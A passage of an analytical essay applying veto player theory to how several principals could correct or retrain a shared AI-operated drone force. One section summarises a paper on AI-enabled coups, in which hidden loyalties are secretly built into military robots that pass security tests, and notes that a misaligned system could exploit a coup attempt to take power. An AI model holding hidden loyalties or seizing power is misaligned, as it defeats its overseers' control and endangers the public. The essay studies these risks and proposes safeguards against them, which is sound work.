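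Their model uses majority voting, so its result does not fully apply to vetoes. Suppose a retrained model will move the drones 3 points closer to what two of the three bodies want and 3 points further from what the third wants, but nobody knows which body will lose. Each gains 1 point on average, so all three may consent. If the losing body knew it would lose, it would use its veto. Uncertainty can therefore help a correction pass when every principal must agree, as it does in Callander and Krehbiel's model before the shock.

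The point about information applies better to this case. If the principals refuse to field a retrained model, they never see how it would have performed on the coast, and the doubts that led them to refuse remain. Unlike voters on a trade reform, they can partly resolve those doubts in advance, because software can be tested before it is fielded. Engineers can run the new model on recordings of past approaches, or let it score live boats while the old model still controls the weapons. Neither test would show how raiders would change their tactics once the new model took over.

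Drift also undermines the reassuring half of the argument, that people can repeal a change they dislike. A fault is like a reform that took effect without a vote, and one unhappy principal cannot repeal it alone. Meanwhile, the other principals may adapt to it. A comment on Fernandez and Rodrik's paper, also called *Resistance to Reform* (2004), points out that people move into the activities a reform rewards and may then vote to keep it, even if they would have rejected it beforehand knowing exactly what its results would be.

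On the coast, the service might reassign half of the staff who used to answer the drones' questions, since the drones now ask so few. A higher threshold would then produce more questions than the remaining staff could handle, so by the time anyone proposed a correction, the service would have a practical objection that it did not have when the fault began. Its ideal point might fall from 70 to 65, which would widen the core to 65–95.

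### Staff leave, but software stays

A force made up of people can change without a joint decision, because its members leave. If a third of a unit leaves each year, regardless of length of service, only about 30 percent of the original members remain after three years. A habit of firing too readily may fade as members leave. Their replacements have had different training and different commanders, and some will ask why the unit fires so readily.

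An AI-operated force has no equivalent turnover. Each drone on the coast runs a copy of the same model, and when one is lost at sea, its replacement gets the same copy. Unless somebody changes the model's parameters, they will be the same after three years, though their effects may change as the boats and the weather do. So a fault that might have faded in a human unit could persist for as long as the principals disagree. This comparison is inferred from how software is copied, not from measurements of human and AI-operated forces.

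Faults can also persist in human units. Veterans teach recruits bad habits as the way things are really done, and a military culture can outlive everyone who created it. Turnover can remove good habits as well as bad ones. Copying also makes a correction easier once everyone has agreed to it, because one retrained model can replace the faulty one on every drone, while no commander can retrain a thousand soldiers in the same way on the same day.

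Replacing a veto holder can also make a fault correctable. Suppose the threshold is 75 and a new chief takes over the service, with an ideal point of 78 instead of 70. The fault is now outside the core, and the three bodies can raise the threshold to anything below 81. Alesina, Ardagna and Trebbi found something similar with budgets, where stabilisation was more likely after a new government took office. But a new chief may be less accommodating than the old one. A chief with an ideal point of 60 would extend the core downwards by 10 points and protect faults that the old chief would have helped to correct.

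## Evidence from legislatures, weapons programmes and wars

Researchers have tested Tsebelis's theory on labour laws, taxes, budgets, inflation and civil wars, but nobody has tested it on an armed force. Most of the tests checked whether less changed where more players had to agree, or where the players' preferences were further apart.

Tsebelis (1999), in *Veto Players and Law Production in Parliamentary Democracies*, examined 75 significant laws on working time and conditions that 15 Western European countries passed between 1981 and 1991. He used experts' placements of parties on a left-right scale to measure the distance between the two veto players furthest apart in each government. Players between those two don't further restrict which laws can pass. Governments with a greater distance passed fewer of these laws, even after he accounted for how long each had been in office.

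The effect was small. Ganghof puts it at about one fewer law for the most divided government than for a one-party government. The result also depends on four exceptional governments, in Belgium, Sweden, Greece and the United Kingdom. Three lasted a very long time, which gave them more time to pass laws. Without these four governments, the relationship is no longer statistically significant, so chance could explain it.

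A much larger test had mixed results. *Veto player theory and reform making in Western Europe* (Angelova, Bäck and colleagues, 2017) covers about 5,600 reforms of social, labour, economic and tax policy in 13 countries over 20 years. Research assistants extracted most of them from more than 1,000 country reports written for businesses and governments. The average was about 18 reforms per country per year. Across all governments, the amount of disagreement between coalition parties made no detectable difference to the number of reforms. But in coalitions that needed every one of their parties for a majority, the predicted number fell from about 21 a year when the parties agreed to about 14 at the greatest disagreement in the data.

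In other coalitions, it is harder to say who has a veto. A coalition with more seats than it needs for a majority can outvote one of its members, and a minority government needs votes from parties outside it. The weak overall result may therefore come from counting the wrong players, although Tsebelis had argued that researchers should count every governing party in both cases. For a shared force, the result suggests that a seat on the governing committee gives a member little power if the others can act without its consent.

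Angelova and colleagues also found that governments introduced about a quarter more reforms in years when the economy shrank. Like the research on budget crises, this counts against the claim that agreement is hardest when it is most needed. But a recession hurts the voters of most parties, so it resembles a fall in the drones' threshold to 40, which all three bodies would want to correct, more than a fall to 75.

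Smaller studies have mixed results too. *Constraining Ministerial Power* (Becher, 2010) examined labour-market reforms in 20 developed countries from 1973 to 2000, and found that a minister's party shaped them only when the veto players were fairly close together. Angelova and colleagues also list a study that found only a marginal effect of veto players on significant bills in Ireland, and another that found no effect on the ratification of 52 international labour conventions.

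Tax reform provides a different kind of test because many countries faced the same shock at about the same time. The United States cut its top tax rates in 1986, and by 1990 nearly every member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had started its own reform. *Why Did All but Two OECD Countries Initiate Tax Reform* (Hallerberg and Basinger, 1996) found that countries with a single veto player made more sweeping cuts, while governments that needed other players' approval had to accept compromises that narrowed their reforms. *Remodeling the Competition for Capital* (2004), by the same researchers, studied taxes on capital from 1980 to 1997 and found that domestic obstacles, including multiple veto players, made a country less likely to follow its competitors.

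Ganghof doubts the first of these results. He thinks the American reform changed governments' minds about tax rates, and argues that it probably changed the minds of the other veto players in each country too, so their number should have made little difference. He reports evidence for this from his own research. Tsebelis cites Australia's Labor government as an example of a single party free to make large cuts, but the Australian Senate, which the government did not control, could have blocked the tax bills. A sufficiently shocking accident might bring the principals of an AI-operated force into agreement, as Ganghof thinks the American reform did with veto players.

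### Many vetoes preserve good and bad patterns alike

Two further studies are more relevant to a faulty force because they show what many veto players tend to preserve. Robert Franzese studied budget deficits in rich democracies and, according to Tsebelis, found that countries with many veto players tended to keep their existing pattern. Italy, with high debt, kept running high deficits, while Switzerland, with low debt, kept running low ones. Countries with single-party governments could break with the past, so their debt did not predict their next deficit well.

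Treisman (2000), in *Decentralization and Inflation*, found something similar in 87 countries during the 1970s and 1980s. He compared federations, where regional governments can create extra veto players, with unitary states. Decentralisation had no clear relationship with how high inflation was, but a country's inflation relative to other countries changed less over time where political power was decentralised. Inflation tended to rise more slowly in federations than in unitary states among the mostly developed countries where it started low, and faster among the mostly developing countries where it started high.

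Treisman explains rising inflation by arguing that federal structures preserved the policies behind it, such as how much independence the central bank had in practice and how easily regional governments could overspend. Inflation can get steadily worse in a country that keeps the same loose policy. Similarly, if raids on the coast keep declining after the threshold has drifted to 75, the drones could fire on weaker and weaker evidence while the setting stays the same.

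Tsebelis regards these two studies as crucial experiments, meaning tests in which two theories predict opposite results. Other researchers had argued that many veto players cause high deficits, because each protects its own spending and leaves the cuts to the others. By that argument, Switzerland should have had large deficits. Tsebelis's theory predicts that Switzerland would keep its small deficits, and it did.

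This suggests that required consent does not push a force towards either caution or aggression. On the coast, the three vetoes that block correction of a faulty threshold of 75 would also have blocked a service that wanted to lower the authorised 90 to 70. But the evidence is correlational, and federations differ from other countries in many ways besides their veto players. A federal constitution is also only a rough indicator of how many people can block a change in monetary policy.

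### Civil wars with several sides

Cunningham's *Veto Players and Civil War Duration* (2006) applied the theory to peace negotiations. He assembled monthly data on all the parties to every civil war begun since the Second World War, and found a strong correlation between the number of veto players and the length of the war. His book *Barriers to Peace in Civil War* (2011) defines a veto player as a party with its own aims for the outcome, a cohesive organisation, and enough military strength to continue the war alone.

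According to a later chapter of the book, a war with four veto players was nearly four times as likely to last thirteen years as a war with two. This does not mean that it lasted four times as long. For example, if one in ten wars with two veto players lasted thirteen years, almost four in ten wars with four would.

Cunningham gives several reasons for the difference. With more parties, fewer settlements are acceptable to everyone, and each party finds it harder to judge how strong the others are. Alliances also shift during the talks, and a party may hold out for better terms. He compares Rwanda, where two combatants began negotiating early and signed an agreement, with Burundi, where talks began only after years of fighting and the last significant rebel group took another decade to leave the war. Rwanda also shows why a signed agreement should not be treated as success, because genocide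 followed within a year of the 1993 agreement.

The correlation could have other causes. Weak governments may face both more rebel groups and longer wars, and a long war gives groups more time to split. Monthly data help with the second problem because they show who was fighting at each stage, but they cannot rule out every unmeasured cause.

The fourfold figure is no guide to how long a dispute over retraining would last, because such a dispute differs from a civil war in several ways. A rebel group loses lives and money when it blocks peace by continuing to fight, while a principal can block retraining by withholding a signature and may lose nothing. Wars can last for years even though all sides suffer losses, so a refusal without losses might last longer still. Fighting also shows each side how strong the others are and can end in exhaustion or defeat, which a disagreement over a model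 does not. Another difference could make the retraining dispute shorter. A rebel group that lays down its weapons may fear that its enemies will then destroy it, but a government that agrees to retrain some drones is not giving up its means of survival.

Cunningham's *Blocking Resolution* (2010) is closer to the problem of an allied force because it studies outside states. It uses data on the goals of foreign interventions in civil wars since the Second World War, and finds that states that intervened with an agenda of their own made wars substantially longer, a much larger effect than that of intervention in general. One reason is that an outside state suffers less from the fighting and so has less incentive to negotiate. In the earlier example of two governments sharing the drones, the one whose fishermen are safe is in a similar position.

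### Who has a veto, how strong it is, and what its holder wants

Ganghof identifies three problems that affect all research on veto players. Researchers have to identify the people who can really block a change, decide whether to treat their vetoes as equally strong, and measure what each person wants.

Identifying veto players is difficult even when the constitution is clear. Tsebelis expects that constitutional court judges will usually be absorbed, because parties choose judges with views similar to their own. Germany's constitutional court nevertheless became an important veto player on tax. Parties and judges there both accept the principle of taxing different kinds of income equally, but the parties also have to think about budgets and elections, so they almost always favour exceptions. The judges do not have those pressures. A Pentagon testing official could differ from a military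 service for the same reason. Both may want safe drones, but only the service has to find crews for the patrols if the drones are grounded.

Vetoes can differ in strength. In a study of welfare states, Huber and colleagues added up the veto points in each country and gave strong federalism and strong second chambers twice the weight of a presidency. Ganghof found no clear theoretical reason for this weighting, which raised the scores of the United States and Switzerland, the two countries that best supported the study's argument. Formal vetoes can also be weak in practice. Small parties have often held the deciding votes in the Australian Senate, but they have been careful not to look obstructive.

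The most serious problem is measuring what the players want. Tsebelis's study of labour laws used parties' general left-right positions, which may be a poor guide to what they wanted on working hours. Ganghof argues that if the test had failed, people would have blamed this measure and kept the theory. If so, the test's success gives the theory little support. Seven years after Ganghof's article, *Veto Players, Reform Processes and Policy Change* (Tsebelis, König and Debus, 2010) still listed the identification of preferences among the field's central issues.

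The table applies Ganghof's questions to the main findings.

| Finding | Is it clear who could block a change? | Did the study distinguish strong vetoes from weak ones? | Does it depend on measuring preferences? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer labour laws | Only in some coalitions | No | Yes, and the measure is crude |
| Fewer reforms of all kinds | Yes, in coalitions that need every party | No | Yes, through party manifestos |
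| Smaller tax cuts | Not always, as in Australia | No | Yes, because it assumes they stayed fixed |
| Persistent deficits | Roughly | No | Much less, since past debt gives the starting point |
| Persistent inflation | No, federalism is a stand-in | No | Much less, since past inflation gives the starting point |
| Longer civil wars | Mostly | To some extent | Yes, to separate the parties' aims |

Politicians' preferences are least likely to explain the findings on deficits and inflation, because those findings rest on where each country started and not on what its politicians wanted. It is hard to think of another simple reason why the same institutions would go with low inflation in some countries and high inflation in others. However, nobody checked who could block each policy. The results on civil wars and on reforms in coalitions that need every party are sounder on that point. Tsebelis's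 own result on labour laws is the least secure. Together, these studies make it likely that veto players slow change in some settings, but they leave the size of the effect very uncertain.

Ganghof and Eppner (2016) found that restrictive veto institutions, such as powerful upper houses, are more likely to be weakened or abolished when the governing parties do not consistently control them. The worst deadlocks may therefore be missing from the data, because countries have removed the vetoes that caused them. The principals of an AI-operated force might likewise abolish a veto that kept a dangerous fault in place. But if changing the rules also requires everyone's consent, a principal that benefits from the fault can block that change too.

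### Aircraft that Congress would not let go

The closest American cases to a blocked withdrawal concern ageing or expensive aircraft. In January 2012, the US Air Force proposed retiring 18 Block 30 Global Hawks, which are large, unarmed surveillance drones. It expected to save about $2.5 billion over five years. It had found the drones more expensive than planned and thought the U-2, a piloted spy plane that first flew in the 1950s, could do the work at lower cost. Congress refused, and its defence authorisation act for fiscal 2013 barred the Air Force from using that year's money to retire the drones and required it to keep them operational until the end of 2014.

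Congress may well have been right to refuse. In February 2014, the Pentagon reversed its position and proposed to keep the Global Hawk and retire the U-2, because it had reduced the drone's operating costs. If Congress had agreed to retire the Global Hawk two years earlier, the Air Force would have lost a drone it soon came to prefer.

In the same budget, the Pentagon asked to retire the whole fleet of A-10s, about 280 attack aircraft designed in the 1970s to support troops on the ground. It estimated the savings at about $3.5 billion over five years. It argued mainly that the slow A-10 could not survive modern air defences and that the Air Force needed the money and mechanics for newer aircraft. Congress refused this too, and kept refusing for years. It had a good argument, since by the end of 2014 A-10s were attacking the Islamic State, which had few air defences, while the new F-35 was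 not yet ready for combat. Some members also had A-10 bases in their states, so their motives were probably mixed. Congress later let the Air Force retire part of the fleet, but the act for fiscal 2026 still required it to keep about 100.

In both cases, unlike in the deadlock on the coast, the Air Force could have retired the aircraft if Congress had done nothing. To prevent this, the House and the Senate had to agree on a ban and the president had to sign it, which he did because it was part of a much larger defence bill. These cases therefore show that legislators who care enough about keeping a force can make its withdrawal depend on their consent, but they do not show that disagreement alone kept a force in service.

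The Air Force wanted to retire both aircraft to spend the money on something else, not because either had a dangerous fault, and a ban on retirement does not stop a commander from grounding an aircraft that seems unsafe. Still, legislators with an AI-operated force based in their districts would have similar reasons to protect it. A ban passed to save jobs could later make it harder to withdraw the force if it behaved badly.

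### Authorisations that outlast their wars

Laws that authorise the use of force are a better example of disagreement preserving the status quo. On 18 September 2001, a week after the attacks on New York and Washington, President Bush signed a law that let him use force against those responsible and anyone who had harboured them. The law had no end date and is still in force. It is a clear case of drift, because presidents of both parties have since relied on it for operations against groups that did not exist in 2001, including the Islamic State.

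In February 2015, President Obama sent Congress a draft law specifically for the war against the Islamic State. Many Republicans thought it restricted the president too much, and many Democrats thought it restricted him too little. Congress never voted on the draft, and the war continued under the 2001 law. In Tsebelis's terms, the existing law seems to have been in the core, although members may also have avoided a vote for electoral reasons.

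Congress eventually repealed its 1991 and 2002 authorisations for war with Iraq in the defence act that President Trump signed in December 2025. This was 14 years after the United States formally ended the war that began in 2003. Trump's first administration had cited the 2002 law as part of its justification for killing the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in Baghdad in 2020. The House voted to repeal the 2002 authorisation in 2021 and the Senate voted to repeal both in 2023, each with President Biden's support, but the two chambers did not pass the same bill. An old authorisation can therefore persist even when most of those who must consent to its repeal would do so. By 2025 the repeal took little power from the president, because he could rely on other legal grounds for most operations he might want.

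The War Powers Resolution of 1973 required the president to withdraw forces from hostilities that Congress had not authorised if both chambers passed a concurrent resolution, which does not need the president's signature. In 1983, the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha*, a deportation case, that Congress cannot change people's legal rights and duties without presenting the measure to the president. The Court did not rule on the War Powers Resolution, but lawyers have generally concluded that the same reasoning invalidates its provision for concurrent resolutions.

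*Chadha* therefore made the president a veto player over ending his own war. Under the 1973 procedure, a majority in each chamber would have been enough. Congress now needs either the president's signature or two thirds of both chambers. In 2019, both chambers voted to end American involvement in the war in Yemen, and Trump vetoed the resolution. The Senate's vote to override him was 53 to 45, short of the required two thirds. A year later, he vetoed a resolution on hostilities against Iran, and that override also failed.

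The votes of early 2026 are weaker evidence for the theory. On 8 January, days after American forces had captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, the Senate voted 52 to 47 to take up a resolution against further hostilities there. The following week, two Republicans changed sides, and the Senate dropped it by 51 to 50, with the vice president breaking the tie. The House rejected a similar measure on a tied vote of 215 to 215. In early March, both chambers voted down resolutions on the war with Iran. The president did not have to veto any of these measures, because supporters lacked the simple majority needed to pass them. A likely veto may have influenced how members voted, but the vote totals cannot show how much.

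The president can end a military operation alone, so the requirement for his signature on a bill to stop a war protects the war only while he wants to continue it. Similarly, if he could ground the coastal drone force by himself, he could stop it in an afternoon, but the legislature would have trouble stopping it against his wishes.

### When more overseers mean less control

Congress might try to compensate for this weakness by having more committees watch the force. *Influencing the Bureaucracy* (Clinton, Lewis and Selin, 2014) gives a reason to doubt that this would work. Its survey went to 6,690 appointed and career executives who ran federal programmes in 2007 and 2008, and 2,225 replied, from 128 agencies and bureaus. The executives rated how much influence various groups had over policy in their agency and estimated how many congressional committees actively oversaw it.

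Clinton and colleagues used the ratings to calculate the White House's influence relative to the committees', on a scale from −4 (Congress dominates completely) to +4 (the White House does). The White House's relative influence was about 0.22 points higher in agencies with three or four committees than in those with one or two. That is nearly a third of a standard deviation, a measure of how much the agencies usually differ. The difference was smaller among executives in the same agency, at 0.07 to 0.09 points. All these comparisons accounted for the agency's political leanings, and the comparisons across agencies also accounted for its range of tasks and its importance to the president's agenda.

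Oversight varies within the Defense Department. Executives in its more political parts, such as the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Missile Defense Agency, reported oversight by seven or eight committees on average. Those in less visible parts, such as the Defense Logistics Agency, reported three or four.

The causation might run the other way, with committees becoming involved because the White House was already taking over. Clinton and colleagues found little sign of this, since executives who said that White House involvement was growing did not report more committees. But the results rely on executives' perceptions in a single period, when Democrats controlled Congress and a Republican was president. Two thirds of those invited did not reply, although respondents and non-respondents had similar party affiliations.

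The result may arise because a larger number of committees are more likely to disagree, and each may leave the work to the others, while the president can act alone. For an AI-operated force, adding committees might give the legislature more hearings but less influence over the drones. The executive could still change the force's behaviour, but in the direction the executive preferred.

### What a test on AI-operated forces would need

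None of this evidence includes a case in which principals disagreed about retraining a fielded AI system. The studies of legislatures count laws, which can mislead because one important reform may matter more than ten small ones. Counting software updates could mislead in the same way, since a force could receive 20 in a year without any of them addressing the fault that some of its principals wanted corrected. A better measure would be how long each known fault continued after someone proposed a workable correction.

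To separate the effect of vetoes from technical delay, researchers would need to know when engineers had a tested replacement ready and when it went into service. If a replacement was ready in March and reached the drones in October, disagreement, installation work or both might explain the seven-month gap. Researchers would also need to know whose consent the rules required and what each principal wanted before the fault appeared. Otherwise they would risk the circular reasoning that Ganghof warns about.

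Researchers could compare forces under one authority with forces under several. But states may share authority mainly over their most dangerous or controversial forces, which could be harder to correct for other reasons. Records of corrections would also leave out those that nobody proposed because they expected a refusal. Most of the data would probably be secret, and a military service that liked the way its drones behaved might never have recorded the behaviour as a fault.

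## When requiring agreement prevents harm

The three vetoes over the coastal drones have mostly been an obstacle so far, because the drones in the example have usually started with a fault. If the drones were behaving well, the same vetoes would protect that behavior too. Tsebelis takes no side on whether stability is good. He expects people who dislike the status quo to want a system that can change it quickly, and people who like it to want one that can't. For example, South Africa under minority rule needed decisive change, while a country that has established civil rights may be better off with a government that can't easily change them.

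A much older defence of vetoes is that they protect people from their rulers. Montesquieu thought that liberty was safer if each half of a legislature could refuse the other. James Madison expected "sinister combinations" to become less likely as two chambers became less alike. Tsebelis cites both, along with Witold Henisz, who found more growth and investment in countries whose political systems make economic rules hard to change. Madison's point is especially strong for armed drones, because a principal might want to change them for a much worse purpose than setting a lower threshold.

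### A force that obeys one person

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) warns that advanced AI could let people seize power by force without help from many others, even in an established democracy. Until now they have always needed that help, and soldiers and officials could refuse to give it. A head of government could replace soldiers with AI systems loyal only to him. The leaders of an AI company could secretly make military robots loyal to themselves, and the robots would pass their security tests and later take part in a coup. Or a few officials could get sole access to systems that surpass humans at strategy, weapons design, persuasion and hacking, and use them to build up power until nobody could stop them.

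Most of the remedies they propose would spread control among more people. They want AI companies to enforce rules against misuse, audit models for secret loyalties and share their most capable systems with several parties. They want governments to adopt principles for official use of advanced AI, oversee the leading projects more closely and buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. Not all of these measures create veto players. A legislature with its own AI system may be better able to resist a coup, but the executive doesn't need the legislature's consent to use his own system.

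A veto over retraining gives more direct protection. Suppose the executive asks engineers to retrain the coastal drones to obey only his office. The service and the legislature would each lose their share of control, so each would refuse, without having to prove that he was planning a coup. In Tsebelis's terms, shared control of the drones lies in the core.

Nobody has yet carried out an AI-enabled coup, so much of the argument rests on forecasts. The part about soldiers needs little forecasting, though, because a drone that follows its software will refuse an unlawful order only if someone has designed it to.

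Someone who is prepared to overthrow the government may also be prepared to ignore a veto. If the executive's own staff can load a new model, the legislature's refusal may not stop them. Engineers could build the veto into the drones by making them reject any model without a digital signature from each of the three bodies. The drones would then also reject an urgent correction that one body refused to sign.

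Veto holders must also be independent of the person they are supposed to stop. The Pentagon officials who review autonomous weapons all answer to the Secretary, so their signatures would be weak protection against him. A legislature run by the executive's loyal supporters would also add little protection, because its preferences would be too close to the executive's for its veto to matter.

A consent rule protects the executive's control if the drones already obey him alone when it takes effect. If the supplier has hidden a loyalty in the model, whoever benefits may be able to veto its removal. The coup argument therefore supports strict checks before deployment as much as vetoes afterwards.

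A veto that prevents a coup would also reduce the risk that an AI system seizes power for itself. Someone who stages a coup with AI has to trust the system to carry it out and cannot easily use people to supervise it, so a misaligned system might use the attempt to take power. But if the force is already misaligned, a veto on retraining increases that risk.

### A veto before research reaches the military

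A veto could also apply before there is a force to correct. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, argue that ethics reviews of AI research fail because the people who write them cannot stop anything. They propose a formal veto over the transfer and deployment of research, but not over inquiry or publication.

Committees could use the veto only when a case met a threshold set in advance, such as credible military integration, surveillance aimed at marginalised groups or a violation of international law. Researchers could appeal, and the rules would protect anyone from retaliation for refusing military work. In decisions on surveillance systems, representatives of the communities under surveillance would have an equal vote with technical experts and ethicists. This would not require a new treaty, because universities could change their contracts and funders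 could attach conditions to grants.

Sahoo and colleagues support the proposal with a small mathematical model in which responsibility weakens as it passes through more organisations. With six organisations and the model's standard settings, only about 13 percent of it remains enforceable. The model assumes that a veto keeps this figure at 100 percent, so it cannot show that a veto would work. They also cite nuclear inspections, medical ethics boards and export controls as precedents. An ethics board that can stop a study is much closer to a veto than an inspector who can only report a violation. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that hostile interests might capture the committees.

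A committee's refusal has a different effect once the force exists, as does engineers' refusal to do military work. Supplying a retrained model is also a transfer, so a committee that never wanted a weapon built could block its repair unless the rules exempted corrections.

### Mistaken corrections

Principals with good intentions can do harm too, by correcting a fault that isn't there. Suppose the three bodies want the same thing from the drones but judge the evidence imperfectly. Each recognises a real fault with probability 0.8 and sees a fault in properly working drones with probability 0.05, and their mistakes are independent. If all three must approve a correction, the chance of fixing a real fault is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 percent, and the chance of acting on a false alarm is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or about 0.01 percent.

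The last two columns of the table no longer assume that all three principals have good intentions. In one column, one principal always supports a harmful change, and each of the other two mistakes the change for a real correction with probability 0.05. In the other, one principal always opposes the correction of a real fault.

| Who must approve | Real faults corrected | False alarms acted on | Harmful changes that pass if one principal wants them | Real faults corrected if one principal likes them |
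|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 51% | 0.01% | 0.25% | 0% |
| Any two | 90% | 0.7% | 9.8% | 64% |
| Any one | 99% | 14% | 100% | 96% |

Requiring unanimity stops a would-be usurper almost every time, but it also lets any one principal block the correction of a fault they like. If two approvals out of three are enough, a harmful change passes about one time in ten. That is much safer than letting any one principal approve changes alone, but still alarming when the change could be a coup.

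*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz 1985) compares two systems, hierarchy and polyarchy, in which two reviewers accept or reject projects. A hierarchy requires both to approve, while a polyarchy requires only one, so either reviewer can accept a project that the other rejects. If the reviewers are equally accurate in both systems, the polyarchy accepts more good projects and more bad ones.

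The two systems differ only on projects that get a mixed review, since both accept a project that two reviewers like and reject one that two reviewers dislike. If projects with mixed reviews are worth undertaking on average, the polyarchy, which accepts them, does better. When good and bad projects are equally common and have equal stakes, they are worth undertaking if a reviewer is more likely to reject a good project than to accept a bad one. With the error rates used here, a principal misses a real fault 20 percent of the time and sees a false one 5 percent of the time, so if two principals are equally careful, either should be able to order a correction alone.

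Sah and Stiglitz also point out that because a hierarchy accepts fewer projects, it must offer a larger reward for each accepted one to get the same effort from the people who come up with them. Engineers on the coast might likewise put less effort into corrections that would need three approvals. In *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (1988), Sah and Stiglitz extended the analysis to how large a committee should be and how much consensus it should require.

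### What the best rule depends on

The choice between the three rules depends on how many proposals address real faults and on the cost of each mistake. Let f be the share of proposals that address a real fault. It tends to be high when the force often misbehaves, and low when people often propose changes that are needless or harmful. Let G be the gain from correcting a real fault and H the harm from making a needless change. If a rule corrects a share R of real faults and acts on a share A of false alarms, its average value per proposal is

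f × G × R − (1 − f) × H × A

The table applies this to 100 proposals, with G set to 1 and all three principals acting in good faith.

| Real faults per 100 proposals | Harm of a needless change (H) | All three | Any two | Any one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1 | 41 | 72 | **77** |
| 50 | 1 | 26 | **44** | 42 |
| 10 | 10 | **5** | 2 | −118 |
| 50 | 100 | **25** | 9 | −664 |

How many principals should have to agree depends on the ratio of the harm that the needless changes would do, if all of them went ahead, to the good that the real corrections would do. If this ratio is below about 0.7, any one principal should be able to order a correction. Between 0.7 and 54, two should have to agree. Unanimity is best only above 54.

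An ordinary dispute over a threshold would rarely meet this demanding condition, but a change that could give one person command of the force might well meet it. The ratio also depends on the remedy. Grounding the drones by mistake for a day means losing a day of patrols, while loading a model with a hidden loyalty could be irreversible. The three bodies might therefore sensibly require one approval for a halt and three for a new model.

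War can weaken or strengthen the case for requiring agreement before a withdrawal. It puts the model in unfamiliar conditions, so more of the alarms are likely to be real. But an unnecessary withdrawal does more harm when raiders are likely to exploit it.

### When principals talk or vote strategically

The calculation assumes that the principals make independent mistakes. If all three rely on the same test report, and the report has the same error rates as a single principal, they correct 80 percent of real faults and act on 5 percent of false alarms under every rule. Under unanimity, the chance of acting on a false alarm therefore rises from 1 in 8,000 to 1 in 20.

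Sharing separate findings works much better. Suppose that half the alarms are real, the stakes are equal, and two of the three principals see a fault. Taken together, all three findings make a real fault about 54 times as likely as a false alarm. If the principals trust each other, the third should change its mind. Requiring unanimity then gives the same results as requiring any two to agree: the principals act on 90 percent of real faults and 0.7 percent of false alarms. But a service that wants to keep the fault could claim that its engineers had found nothing.

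Principals who cannot share their findings may vote strategically, a problem game theorists know from unanimous juries. If all three must approve, a principal's vote matters only when the other two have approved. Suppose one principal sees no fault. If the other two approved because each saw one, the odds are 54 to 1 that the fault is real, so the first principal should approve against its own judgement.

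But once every principal reasons this way, an approval is weaker evidence of a fault. In equilibrium, each principal that sees no fault still approves about 37 percent of the time. Unanimity then corrects 67 percent of real faults and acts on 6.4 percent of false alarms, which is worse on both measures than a rule requiring any two approvals. If the ratio of harm to good is above 54, a principal that sees no fault should still refuse, and the problem disappears. Strategic voting therefore undermines unanimity only where it was already the wrong rule.

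Sah and Stiglitz found something similar in a model where reviewers choose their own standards. A reviewer in a hierarchy is less strict than one in a polyarchy, because a second reviewer must also approve. This can reverse which system does better. When standards are fixed, a worse set of projects favours the hierarchy. But in one example where reviewers adjust their standards, the polyarchy does better when fewer than half the projects are good. That example assumes that good and bad projects have equal stakes and that errors are spread evenly over a range. Principals who assume that somebody else will catch mistakes can therefore undo much of the benefit of requiring another approval.

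### Can more vetoes make correction easier?

Several researchers dispute the trade-off accepted so far, in which vetoes that protect good behaviour also hold up corrections. Gehlbach and Malesky (2010), in *The Contribution of Veto Players to Economic Reform*, argue that veto players can encourage reform by weakening special interests that prefer an inefficient version of it. Tommasi, Scartascini and Stein (2010), in *Veto Players and Policy Trade-Offs*, say this argument assumes that veto players are likely to prefer efficient policies, while interest groups may lobby or bribe for inefficient ones. Gehlbach and Malesky also argue that having several veto players makes a reform harder to reverse, and they found support for their account in Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union.

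On the coast, the supplier might prefer to sell a cheap adjustment that hides the fault instead of retraining the model. If the legislature and the executive must approve the change as well as the service, the supplier has to win over three bodies instead of one, and the attempt may not be worth it. The vetoes would then make the correction that everybody else wants more likely. The argument is weaker when one of the veto players is itself the special interest, as the service is when it prefers a threshold of 75.

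*The Role of Veto Players in Economic Reform* (2007), an earlier draft by Gehlbach and Malesky, gives a different explanation. Adding a veto player can make change more likely if all the veto players want to move in the same direction and the new one controls the agenda. Something like this can happen with the threshold. The executive alone would raise it from 75 only to 80, while a legislature that gained a veto and the right to propose could get it raised to almost 85.

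Some American evidence supports the same conclusion. *Divided we reform?*, a study of welfare policy between 1978 and 2010, found that US states were about 25 percent more likely to adopt a reform under divided government than under unified government. Its case studies suggest that the governor, the senate and the house competed with one another over policy. Rival principals might likewise compete to correct a force if voters cared about it as much as they care about welfare.

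In a working paper from the Inter-American Development Bank, Tommasi and colleagues compared countries' ability to keep policies stable with their ability to adapt them. After allowing for income, region and legal tradition, they did not find the expected trade-off, and countries with more veto players did not adapt less. Chile, for example, seems to have both more credible policies than Argentina and a better record of adjusting them. Good government in general might improve both abilities, so these comparisons are weak evidence of what would happen if one country added a veto.

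The paper therefore also offers two models of how repeated dealings could remove the trade-off. In one, three players want different policies, and events occasionally shift what all of them want in the same direction. If only two players, chosen at random each period, hold vetoes, each has a one in three chance of losing its veto in the next period. They may therefore make today's policy impossible to change, to protect it from whoever comes next. If all three hold vetoes, none of them fears exclusion, so they don't lock the policy and it can adapt.

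Whether veto holders lock a policy depends partly on the size of the disagreement. If the three ideal policies are 12 points apart, two veto holders will lock the policy when the typical shift is less than about 5 points. When the typical shift is larger, they would rather keep the freedom to adapt. For similar reasons, a military service that expects to lose its say over the drones might write its preferred threshold into a long contract. A secure veto could make it more willing to leave the threshold adjustable.

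The other model has no final period. In each period, one player needs the whole budget most, and everyone benefits a little if that player gets it. The proposer is tempted to keep the money instead, but must buy the consent of the other veto players, which is more expensive when there are more of them. Anyone who cheats also loses the others' cooperation in every later period.

Suppose five players each gain a fifth of the budget's value whenever the money goes where it should. If two must agree, cooperation lasts only if players value the next period at least 71 percent as much as the present one, but if four must agree, 56 percent is enough. When cooperation lasts, the budget can follow changing needs, and it doesn't change merely because someone new is in charge. Two allied governments that expect to run patrols together for decades might likewise cooperate over their drones.

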